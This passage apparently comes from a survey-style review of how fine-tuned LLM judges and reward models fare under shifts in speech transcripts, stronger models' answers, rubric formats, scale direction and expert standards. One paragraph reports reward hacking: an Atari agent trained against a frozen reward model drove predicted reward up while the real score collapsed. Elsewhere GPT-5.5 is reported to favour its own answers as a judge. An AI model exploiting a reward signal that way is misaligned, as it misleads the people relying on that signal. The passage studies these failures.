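Some fine-tuned judges also cope well with transcribed speech. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested hallucination detectors, which check claims against a source text, including the paper's own 8-billion-parameter model, also called FaithLens. Eleven of the 12 test sets come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of fact-checking datasets. Two of these eleven belong to TofuEval, which contains summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. The table gives macro-F1 for a selection of models.

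| Model | Type | Interviews | Council meetings | Average of all 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | Fine-tuned | 85.1 | 87.2 | 86.4 |
| MiniCheck | Fine-tuned | 74.3 | 77.8 | 80.7 |
| ClearCheck | Fine-tuned | 67.8 | 75.8 | 80.1 |
| FactCG | Fine-tuned | 79.1 | 71.9 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 71.5 | 76.9 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Prompted | 85.4 | 79.8 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | Prompted | 83.5 | 91.4 | 84.4 |

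FaithLens did about as well on speech as on other material. Its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, had scored 50.8 on interviews and 62.3 on council meetings, so training greatly improved both scores.

The other fine-tuned models did worse. On interviews, the study's five fine-tuned models scored an average of 3.8 points below their own overall averages, and the ten prompted models scored 4.3 points below theirs. On council meetings, the fine-tuned models scored 2.4 points below their averages, while the prompted models scored 1.5 points above. Relative to their own averages, the fine-tuned models therefore had a disadvantage of about 4 points on council meetings and none on interviews, far less than what happened to Prometheus.

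Given these results, transcribed speech alone is unlikely to make a fine-tuned judge unreliable, although checking one claim against a text is a narrower task than grading an answer by a rubric, and council meetings are more orderly than project meetings.

### An experiment with invented names

The fact-checking results leave open what tags do to a judge. To find out, researchers could have Prometheus score the same responses with tags and with invented names. No one seems to have published this comparison for a fine-tuned judge. Thonet and colleagues proposed putting invented names into the transcripts, but the assistants might then write different answers, which people would have to grade afresh. It is simpler to change only the text that Prometheus reads:

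1. Take the 390 existing responses and the expert's scores for them.
2. Choose an invented name for each tag in a meeting and use it throughout the questions, responses and reference answers, including where an assistant dropped the brackets.
3. Have Prometheus grade both versions with the same rubric and settings.
4. Compare the two correlations with the expert's scores.
5. Repeat with other sets of names, in case one set happens to matter, and have the expert regrade a sample to check that the names don't affect human scores.

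Masking names doesn't change the facts, so the original human scores should still apply. This would be a clean case of covariate shift, and any consistent change in agreement would come from the names.

The existing data are probably enough to detect a large effect. Suppose replacing the tags with names raised the correlation from 0.24 to 0.45, and Prometheus's two sets of scores correlated with each other at 0.5. The standard error of the increase would be about 0.05 if all 390 responses were independent, and 0.08 if the three answers to each question counted as one observation. An increase of 0.21 would be detectable either way, but one of 0.05 would not. Only the scores of responses with a tag in the graded text could change, which limits the possible effect.

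Two more versions would help explain the result. One would replace the tags with names that look alike, such as Daniel and Daniela. If agreement rose with Petra and Tomas but not with these names, the problem would be that the tags look alike. If it rose with both pairs, that would point to the tags' unfamiliar form. The other version would keep the tags but expand the short references, so that [PERSON10] became "[PERSON10] is leaving the project." If this raised agreement more than the names did, short references would be the larger cause. If the correlation stayed near 0.25 in every version, neither tags nor short references could explain much of the disagreement, and the rubric and the weak base model would be the next things to test.

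## Responses from newer or different models

A judge that keeps grading the same kind of question still meets unfamiliar answers, because developers keep releasing new models. PandaLM's training answers, for example, came from much weaker models than those in use today. In the most controlled experiment on this problem, judges were trained on answers to maths problems from either weaker, mostly older models or stronger ones. When grading the stronger models' answers, the judges trained on weaker models' answers were about 4 percentage points less accurate than the others. Comparing one judge's accuracy on old and new answers is less informative, because stronger models' mistakes are harder for any judge to find.

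### Rarer and subtler mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 general-purpose models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then checked solutions from all 15 without seeing the correct answers. When the solutions came from stronger models, the checkers accepted slightly more of the correct ones but also far more of the wrong ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

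Weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors, which a checker can spot without solving the problem. A strong model that overlooks a case early tends to reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution reads well despite being wrong. Zhou and colleagues used another language model to count surface errors and found fewer in stronger models' solutions.

Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, which lowers chance-corrected agreement further. Suppose a judge has the two rejection rates above and rejects 5% of correct answers. The older model gets 50% of its answers wrong, and the newer one gets 10% wrong.

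| Out of 100 answers | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 34 | 1.7 |
| Correct answers the judge rejects | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 93% | 27% |
| Judge's accuracy | 82% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.63 | 0.14 |

Accuracy rises, because the judge accepts nearly everything and nearly everything is now correct. But most of its rejections are mistakes.

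None of this requires fine-tuning, and the models in Zhou and colleagues' study had no special training as judges. A fine-tuned judge's shortcuts may also stop working. If only the better training answers had clear headings, the judge may have learned to reward headings, which won't help it identify better answers once every model uses them.

### An experiment with weak and strong models

Singh and colleagues, who treat questions and responses as separate distributions, kept the questions the same and changed the models that answered them. They used two datasets with answer keys. DeepScaleR has 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro has 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and psychology.

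Each model answered every question 20 times, and its pass rate was the share of correct answers. The models formed two clear groups. On DeepScaleR, the weak models, such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, had pass rates of 17–26%, and the strong ones, such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, had pass rates of 42–50%. On MMLU-Pro, the ranges were 34–43% and 56–69%. The strong models were mostly newer, so the two groups stand in for past and future models.

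Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising which of two models was better. The weak and strong test sets also used the same questions.

Singh and colleagues trained judges from three base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. No judge trained on answers from its own base model. GPT-4o wrote several verdicts with explanations for each training pair, and the answer key showed which verdicts were right. The team then used three training recipes:

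- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the next-token training that earlier judges used, here on the correct verdicts only.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a correct verdict y⁺ and an incorrect verdict y⁻ for the same input x.
- The combined recipe adds the two losses with equal weight.

DPO compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π₀. Its loss is

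L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls when training makes the correct verdict more likely relative to the incorrect one. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

A judge scored a point only if it chose the correct answer in both possible orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Because the labels come from an answer key, the standard cannot change between the weak and strong sets, which makes this a clean case of covariate shift. But the scores measure how well judges recognise correct answers, not how well they agree with people, who may also care about clarity or tone.

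### Five measures

J_weak is a judge trained on weak models' responses, and A_strong(J_weak) is its accuracy on strong models' responses. The example is Ministral-8B with the combined recipe on DeepScaleR.

| Measure | What it compares | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | A weak-trained judge on strong and weak responses | A_strong(J_weak) − A_weak(J_weak) | 53.26 − 56.72 = −3.46 |
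| RefreshAdvantage | Strong-trained and weak-trained judges on strong responses | A_strong(J_strong) − A_strong(J_weak) | 60.86 − 53.26 = 7.60 |
| BackCompatibility | Strong-trained and weak-trained judges on weak responses | A_weak(J_strong) − A_weak(J_weak) | 58.82 − 56.72 = 2.10 |
| CompatibilityShift | A strong-trained judge on weak and strong responses | A_weak(J_strong) − A_strong(J_strong) | 58.82 − 60.86 = −2.04 |
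| QuestionGen | A judge on unseen and seen questions, with new responses to both | A_unseen(J) − A_seen(J) | 60.86 − 67.30 = −6.44 |

The QuestionGen example uses the strong-trained judge and strong responses. The other four measures use questions that were not in the training data.

For FutureProof, the weak-trained judge was right on 56.72% of the weak pairs and 53.26% of the strong pairs, a drop of 3.46 points on stronger models' answers. The strong-trained judge scored 7.60 points higher on the same strong pairs.

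### Results on DeepScaleR

All nine judges trained on weak responses did worse on strong responses than on weak ones. Their nine counterparts trained on strong responses all did better than they did on strong responses.

| Base model and recipe | J_weak, weak responses | J_weak, strong responses | J_strong, weak responses | J_strong, strong responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 44.1% | 42.2% |
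| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, combined | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Ministral-8B, combined | 56.7% | 53.3% | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-24B, combined | 71.4% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

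RefreshAdvantage was 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT and 4.0 to 7.6 points with the other two recipes. Each test set had 2,500 pairs, so a single score has a standard error of about 1 point. The smallest gains could be due to chance, but the larger ones are unlikely to be.

Singh and colleagues attribute the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B with DPO and conclude that new training data help larger judges more. Their table of scores does not support this. It shows the 7.6-point gain for Ministral-8B with the combined recipe. With DPO alone, the two judges gained almost the same amount, 4.3 and 4.4 points.

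### Harder pairs or unfamiliar responses?

If pairs from strong models were harder to judge, FutureProof would be negative even if training data made no difference. Suppose strong pairs lower every judge's accuracy by d. A judge that scores a on weak pairs would then score a − d on strong pairs, so its FutureProof would be −d. RefreshAdvantage compares two judges on the same strong pairs, so d cancels out.

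The untrained base models also did worse on strong responses, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, although they had not trained on weak ones for this task. The DeepScaleR scores in the table are averages over the three base models and, for the trained judges, also over the three recipes.

| Judges | Weak responses | Strong responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 31.6% | −3.5 |
| Trained on weak responses | 54.5% | 50.9% | −3.6 |
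| Trained on strong responses | 53.4% | 55.0% | +1.6 |

The weak-trained judges lost about as much accuracy as the untrained models, so their negative FutureProof scores alone are poor evidence of domain shift. Training on weak responses improved accuracy by about 19 points on both kinds of response. The comparison with untrained models is rough because their accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing, which left less room for it to differ between the two kinds.

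The strong-trained judges are better evidence, because eight of the nine did better on strong responses than on weak ones, even though the strong pairs seem to be harder. RefreshAdvantage, their lead over the weak-trained judges on strong responses, averaged 4.1 points. If strong responses were simply better training material for any purpose, the strong-trained judges should also have outscored the weak-trained judges on weak responses, but they scored 1.1 points lower on average. So most of the benefit seems to come from the match between training and test responses.

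The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where Singh and colleagues trained only the two Mistral-family models. The weak-trained judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong responses, and the untrained models lost 1.3 and 1.4. RefreshAdvantage ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that response shift may matter less for questions that depend mainly on knowledge than for difficult maths.

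### Unseen questions and further training

New questions caused larger losses than new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons on DeepScaleR, judges did worse on unseen questions than on new responses to questions from their training data. The average loss was 4.9 points and the largest was 10.2, for Mistral-24B with the combined recipe. On MMLU-Pro, judges did worse on unseen questions in all 12 comparisons. The untrained models scored almost the same on both sets of DeepScaleR questions, which rules out a difference in difficulty as the main cause.

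A judge may have partly memorized the correct answers to its training questions, which would help it grade any new response to them. The losses on unseen questions are not domain shift, since those questions came from the same source as the training questions. But a test that reuses training questions will make a judge look better than it is, even if every response is new.

Singh and colleagues also took the DPO judges trained on weak responses and continued training them on strong ones, instead of starting from scratch. They report that this made the judges more future-proof, and that for the two Mistral-family models, the updated judges did nearly as well as those trained from scratch. The judges' scores on unseen questions are less encouraging.

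| Judge, DPO, strong responses | Weak-trained | After further training | Trained on strong responses from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Training a judge on the strong data from the start was still 3.7 to 4.3 points better for all three. Ministral-8B's FutureProof score improved from −1.55 to −0.44, but only because its accuracy on weak responses fell from 56.4% to 55.3%. The further training made only one pass through the strong data, compared with three when training from the start, so a longer run might have helped more.

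### Reward models

A reward model is closely related to a fine-tuned judge. It usually gives each response a single number, which developers use to train another model. That model's responses change as it learns, so they can become unlike the ones the reward model was trained on. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) shows this with Atari games. When a new agent trained against a frozen reward model, the predicted reward rose while the actual game score collapsed.

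Changing questions and responses separately also predates the work on judges. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) tested reward models with unfamiliar prompts, unfamiliar responses or both.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared two kinds of reward model. An explicit one learns to output a score. An implicit one is derived from a model trained with DPO and scores a response as β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], the quantity inside the DPO loss. They trained both kinds on every combination of three base models and three preference datasets. On average, both kinds chose the preferred response about 77% of the time on familiar data. The explicit models generalised slightly better, averaging 66% on other datasets compared with 63% for the implicit ones.

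The drop of 10 points or more doesn't isolate the effect of new responses, because the datasets also differ in their questions and in whether GPT-4 or people supplied the preferences. In a narrower test, Lin, Seto and colleagues kept the questions from one dataset, UltraFeedback, and had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers, with GPT-4 supplying the preferences. The explicit reward model again did better, but it was already 2.7 points ahead on the original answers, so this is weak evidence that it generalizes better to new ones.

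*Generalization Analogies* (2023) reports a more favourable result for reward models built on LLaMA, which generalised remarkably well across a wide range of extreme changes in the data. This was partly because they gave higher scores to low-perplexity responses, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. That tendency helps when bad answers are clumsy, but it would probably help less with strong models, whose wrong answers are fluent too.

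### Hallucination detectors on newer summaries

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran the same hallucination detectors on human-labelled summaries from several generations of models. The AggreFact summaries came from T5, BART and PEGASUS, which predate ChatGPT. RAGTruth and TofuEval contain summaries by later models such as GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, and FaithBench contains summaries by ten newer models, including GPT-4o.

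The table shows average balanced accuracy, the mean of a detector's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Random guessing would score 50%. The prompted models all used the same step-by-step prompt.

| Detectors | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval council meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven fine-tuned detectors | 76% | 62% | 63% | 53% |
| Six prompted models | 76% | 77% | 73% | 58% |

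The fine-tuned detectors and the prompted models performed equally well on the oldest summaries. On the newer summaries in RAGTruth, the detectors lost 14 points while the prompted models gained 1, so the newer summaries were not simply harder for everyone. This pattern fits domain shift, although the source texts also changed.

Part of the loss came from checking whole summaries at once. When Tamber and colleagues split each summary into separate claims, the fine-tuned detectors averaged 73% on AggreFact and 66% on RAGTruth, a drop about half as large as before. One fine-tuned detector, the 7-billion-parameter Bespoke-MiniCheck, hardly declined even on whole summaries, scoring 80% on AggreFact and 79% on both RAGTruth and TofuEval.

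The low scores on FaithBench are harder to interpret. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had 11 people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, label summaries by the ten models. In their tests, fine-tuned detectors had balanced accuracies of 49–56% and prompted GPT models 45–58%. But they had chosen articles whose summaries made popular detectors disagree. If two detectors disagree on every item, exactly one is right each time, so their average accuracy must be 50% however good they are. FaithBench did not require total disagreement and also tested detectors that played no part in the selection, but the selection still makes low scores likely. The scores therefore cannot show how much worse detectors do on newer models' summaries in general.

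Labelled examples helped a great deal on this difficult set. FaithJudge, a method from Tamber and colleagues, shows a prompted judge summaries that other models wrote of the same article, with labels from human graders. With nine such summaries, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84%, while the best result without them was 69%. The examples may have taught the judge what the human graders counted as an error and which mistakes models make on that article. FaithJudge still needs people to label several summaries of every article it covers.

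### When changing the model hardly matters

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model that wrote the errors had almost no effect on a fine-tuned detector's performance. They took human-written peer reviews of scientific papers and had Qwen3-32B insert false statements, such as a wrong number or a claim that the paper lacks a comparison it contains. They fine-tuned the detector on these reviews and tested it on reviews with errors inserted by Mistral-Small-3.1 or Llama-3.3-70B. Its F1 score changed by between −2.0 and +1.9 points.

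The change was much narrower than in the other experiments. People had written most of each review, and all three models edited individual sentences using the same detailed list of error types. The models therefore had little influence on style, and they inserted errors deliberately rather than making them while trying to write a correct review. The result is good evidence that the detector did not depend on Qwen's wording, but it does not show that a judge will handle whole responses from a stronger model equally well.

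A detector trained only on inserted errors raised false alarms more often on real reviews than in the synthetic test. Two experts read 1,161 real reviews and found mistaken claims about the reviewed paper in 20. The detector flagged all 20, but it also flagged 22% of the other reviews, compared with about 13% of the error-free reviews in the synthetic test. Only 20 of its 272 flags were correct. The same model without this training found 19 of the 20 errors and wrongly flagged 30% of the other reviews, so fine-tuning helped mostly by reducing false alarms.

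## Unfamiliar rubrics, formats and standards of quality

A judge can agree less with human graders even when the questions and responses are ordinary. It may have to give its verdict in a format it wasn't trained on, or the new graders may apply different standards from the graders whose judgments it was trained on. An unfamiliar format can make a judge look far worse than it is, and changing the prompt sometimes fixes this. A difference in standards is harder to detect and correct.

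### Four judges on one another's tests

Huang and colleagues ran JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on one another's test sets, changing each judge's usual prompt as little as possible. In three of the test sets, the judge decides which of two responses is better, while in Prometheus's it gives a score from 1 to 5.

| Judge | JudgeLM test, accuracy | PandaLM test, accuracy | Auto-J test, agreement | Prometheus test, Pearson |
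|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B, comparing two responses | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | – |
| Prometheus-13B, grading each response | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Prometheus was trained only to grade single responses. When asked to compare two responses, it reached 24.6% accuracy on JudgeLM's test, which is worse than guessing at random among a win, a loss and a tie. Huang and colleagues then had it grade each response separately and compared the two scores, which raised its accuracy to 54.2%. The weights, questions and responses were the same both times, so about 30 points of the loss came from the format. With separate grading, Prometheus did better than JudgeLM and PandaLM on Auto-J's human-labeled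 test, although both were trained on comparisons.

Even with separate grading, Prometheus was 28 points behind JudgeLM on JudgeLM's own test. Ties probably account for some of the gap. A judge that used all five scores equally often would give two unrelated responses the same score 20% of the time, even when one is slightly better. JudgeLM also had an advantage because GPT-4 supplied the labels for both its training data and its test.

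The opposite change, from comparing to scoring, is harder to interpret. JudgeLM and PandaLM had correlations of only about 0.4 on Prometheus's test, but that test also included rubrics, which neither judge was trained on. Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, reached 0.61, close to GPT-3.5's 0.64. Training on the scoring format may explain Auto-J's higher correlation, but it is also a larger model than the other two.

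Huang and colleagues conclude that each judge is tied to its own evaluation scheme. This is convincing for switches between comparing answers and scoring them individually. When the format stayed pairwise, the losses were much smaller, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's test. Multi-turn conversations were also unfamiliar, since all four judges had been trained on single exchanges. On MT-Bench they scored 49–55%, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

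Format also affects the comparison with models not fine-tuned as judges. Kim and colleagues found it extremely difficult to get a readable score from Llama-2-Chat, the base model of Prometheus, and had to search its output for patterns such as "4 out of 5". Some of the improvement from training Prometheus may therefore come from learning to state a score clearly, and the base model's near-zero correlation on MT Bench may understate its ability to judge quality.

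Prometheus 2 was trained in both scoring and comparing, but it did badly on a task that differed from its training in nearly every other way. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), judges assess plans in which an AI agent calls a series of software tools. They give 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four qualities, such as choosing the right tools and putting them in the right order. The correct scores come from a program that compares each plan with a verified solution. On a sample of 120 records, the program matched a human annotator 92.7% of the time. Prometheus 2's scores were 57–69% aligned with the program's, on a measure where a judge whose scores were unrelated to the program's would get about 50%. Six general-purpose judges were mostly 20 to 30 points higher.

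Showing Prometheus 2 the verified solution lowered its alignment by 1 to 4 points in all 15 combinations of difficulty and agent model. The drop is odd for a judge trained with reference answers. However, those references were written replies, and this one was a list of tool calls. The result doesn't show how much of the failure was due to format, because Verma and colleagues changed the subject, the kind of response and the scale together.

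### What the numbers on a scale mean

A judge can recognise quality and still use the scale backwards. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) asked prompted models to rate shopping chatbots for toxicity on a scale where 5 means harmless. Llama 3.1 8B's ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.54 with the human ratings. Reversing its scores raised alpha to 0.39, so the model had partly inverted the scale. Given the longer guidelines that the human annotators had used, the model reached an alpha of 0.64.

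A judge fine-tuned on one dataset would learn the direction of that dataset's scale, but other datasets may use the opposite direction. In ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements, the most toxic text has the highest scores. Janusko and colleagues therefore subtracted each ToxiGen rating from 6 before using the dataset as a test. Without that step, a correlation of 0.7 would have appeared as −0.7.

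Even renumbering a scale can affect how well a judge agrees with human graders. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) asked prompted models to rate the coherence of news summaries on a five-point scale numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. Llama-3.1-8B's correlation with human ratings was 0.41, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.45, respectively. On the 2–6 scale, it gave far too many 4s. Fujinuma did not test judges like Prometheus, noting that their training ties them to scores from 1 to 5. They could well be more sensitive to the numbering, since they never had to give a 6 or a 7 in training.

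Wider scales also change the judgements. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six prompted models rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Everyone could use fractions, so even the shortest scale allowed fine distinctions. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's, falls when one rater consistently scores higher than another. Agreement between the average human and average model scores was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

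If the scale did not affect a model's judgment of a response, its three scores would match after conversion to a common range. They nearly did for toxic statements, where the models' self-agreement averaged 0.95. For answers to open-ended chat questions, the average was 0.74, and Mistral-7B's self-agreement was only 0.48.

Converting scores by arithmetic can also change what they mean, because a rubric defines each number. Suppose a correct but incomplete answer scores 3 on a 5-point rubric and 7 on a 10-point rubric, where a 6 means the answer has a minor error. Doubling the 3 gives a 6, so the answer is scored as if it had an error, and it fails if the pass mark is 7. Pearson correlation would not reveal the change, as with Prometheus's doubled scores in the meeting study.

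### When real grades are unevenly spread

Prometheus trained on 20,000 examples of each score, but real responses rarely divide so evenly. This matters whenever a response leaves the judge in doubt. Let P_train(y) be the share of training responses with score y, and P_new(y) the share in the new material. If responses that deserve a given score look the same in both places, the right probabilities for the new material are

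P_new(y | x) ∝ P_train(y | x) × P_new(y) / P_train(y)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a judge was trained on data spread evenly across five scores, and it gives a response equal probability of being a 2 or a 4. In the new material, 5% of responses deserve a 2 and 40% deserve a 4. Adjusting for these frequencies gives the 2 a weight of 0.5 × 0.05/0.20 = 0.125 and the 4 a weight of 0.5 × 0.40/0.20 = 1, so the probability of a 4 is 89%. A judge that still treats the two scores as equally likely will be too harsh on many good responses. This is called label shift. P(y | x) changes, as it does in concept shift, but the standard for each score stays the same. Label shift usually affects the judge's exact scores more than its ranking of the responses.

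In *SedarEval*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark of 1,000 questions, each with its own rubric listing what earns and loses points. They trained a judge on real responses with human scores, which were unevenly distributed. The distribution differed between the training and test data, but the judge's scores on the test data were distributed much like the human ones. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness. It shows that the judge did not simply reproduce the training proportions, but it is little evidence of how accurately the judge scored individual responses, since randomly shuffling the human scores would also preserve their distribution while destroying any correlation with quality.

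Their other two tests are more informative about individual responses. In one, they held out some questions, and in the other, they held out some of the models that wrote the responses.

| Judge | Pearson, unseen questions | Pearson, unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| SedarEval's trained judge | 0.738 | 0.380 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.822 | 0.822 |

On unseen questions, each with a rubric it had not seen, the judge still did better than GPT-3.5, though not as well as GPT-4. The rubrics had a familiar layout and came from the same annotation project, so this was a test of new content in a known format.

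Fan and colleagues' results are not good evidence on whether unseen models lower the trained judge's correlation, because some of the published figures are probably copying errors. The reported correlation falls by half, to 0.380, on unseen models, but every other measure for the trained judge is identical in the two tests, including an exact-score accuracy of 59.0%. Every figure for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is also identical, and two different test sets are unlikely to give the same results to three decimal places. The 0.380 may be the only correct figure for unseen models, or it may itself be wrong. Fan and colleagues write that the judge performed well in both tests and do not comment on the difference.

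### When experts want something else

Concept shift can arise when experts replace ordinary users as graders. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared GPT-4's preferences with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group chose the better of two answers, one by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5, to each of 25 requests from its own field. Ten members of the public did the same in each field.

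| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and the public | 80% | 80% |

The experts' reasons help explain the gap. GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts wanted short, simple explanations that a client could follow. One psychologist worried that too much information could upset a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Telling GPT-4 to act as a psychologist lowered its agreement with the psychologists on clarity from 70% to 40%. GPT-4 also overlooked harmful advice, such as a diagnosis suggested from a few vague symptoms, which may be due to a lack of knowledge as much as a different standard.

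These differences are based on few questions. All of GPT-4's overall agreement rates are multiples of 4%, as they would be if GPT-4 gave one verdict on each of 25 questions. The gain from acting as an expert would then be one question in each field, and the drop on clarity about three questions out of ten. Across both fields, GPT-4 would have matched the experts on 31 of 50 questions and the public on 40, which is only borderline evidence of a real difference. Szymanski and colleagues report much stronger evidence (p < 0.0001), presumably because they counted raters separately.

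Models like GPT-4 may learn what counts as a good answer mostly from the preferences of ordinary users. If so, many fine-tuned judges will have inherited that standard of quality, because they trained on GPT-4's verdicts or on public votes.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports a much larger gap. The study used SummEval, in which three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries under the same written instructions. Scores from a prompted 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers' ratings.

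One crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the ratings were not random. But the crowdworkers' scores depended on which article was being summarized and hardly at all on which of 16 systems had written the summary. For the experts, the choice of system explained 18–34% of the variation in scores. Both groups would still have passed the usual check on human data, which is whether the graders agree with one another.

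This is an extreme case, and it may not be a disagreement about quality, because ratings that don't distinguish between 16 systems are a poor measure of summary quality. The experts also rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second, so the two groups differed in procedure as well as expertise. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause but points to a precedent in machine translation, where professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently.

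Stronger models still disagree with experts when used as judges. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists and prompted judges compared the same answers to doctors' questions. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about the best tool but not about the order of the rest. Kendall's τ with the specialists' rankings averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, so its low result is partly due to bias rather than entirely to a different standard of quality.

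### Why the inputs cannot reveal concept shift

Suppose a judge learned from grades given by ordinary users, who pass any clear answer about medicines. Pharmacists then take over the grading, and they also require a warning about side effects. The next 100 answers contain the same mix of types as before.

| Answer | Number | Users | Pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, with a warning | 40 | Pass | Pass |
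| Clear, no warning | 40 | Pass | Fail |
| Unclear, with a warning | 10 | Fail | Fail |
| Unclear, no warning | 10 | Fail | Fail |

A judge that reads every answer perfectly and applies the users' standard agrees with the users on all 100 answers but with the pharmacists on only 60. The answers have the same vocabulary, length and topics as before, and the judge's scores and confidence are also unchanged because they depend only on the text it reads. Only grades from pharmacists can reveal the change in standard. A few would be enough, since the judge would disagree with the pharmacists on about 8 of every 20 answers.

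Better reading hardly helps. Let s be the share of answers on which the two standards agree, and suppose the judge misapplies the users' standard at random on a share e of answers. Its agreement with the pharmacists is

s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e

With s = 0.6, reducing e from 0.2 to 0 raises agreement with the users from 80% to 100%, but agreement with the pharmacists only from 56% to 60%. If s were 0.5, reducing e would not change agreement with the pharmacists, and if s were below 0.5, it would lower that agreement.

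Narayanan's results follow this pattern. As the Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, their average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while their correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the largest model's did.

### Writing the standard down

A judge that reads its instructions can follow a new standard if someone describes it well enough. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, experts wrote separate criteria for each task, and judges marked whether a response met each one. On 101 tasks, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.59 between two experts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.54. The experts had already decided what mattered when they wrote the criteria, so the judges only had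 to check for it.

Longer general instructions are less dependable. *CQA-Eval* (2025) gave GPT-4o the detailed guidelines that clinical experts had used to grade answers to medical questions. On a three-point scale, the guidelines improved its agreement with the experts on correctness but reduced it on relevance. Even so, GPT-4o could agree with the experts on both criteria about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

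Fine-tuned judges may benefit less, since some don't respond much to new instructions. In the pharmacists' case, Prometheus would need to follow an instruction about side-effect warnings even where its training had rewarded clear answers that lacked them.

Few tests so far have compared fine-tuned judges with domain experts. The closest example is the test of M-Prometheus on commercial chat conversations that experts had scored. Those conversations also differed from the model's training data, so the result cannot show how much of the disagreement came from the experts' standard of quality.

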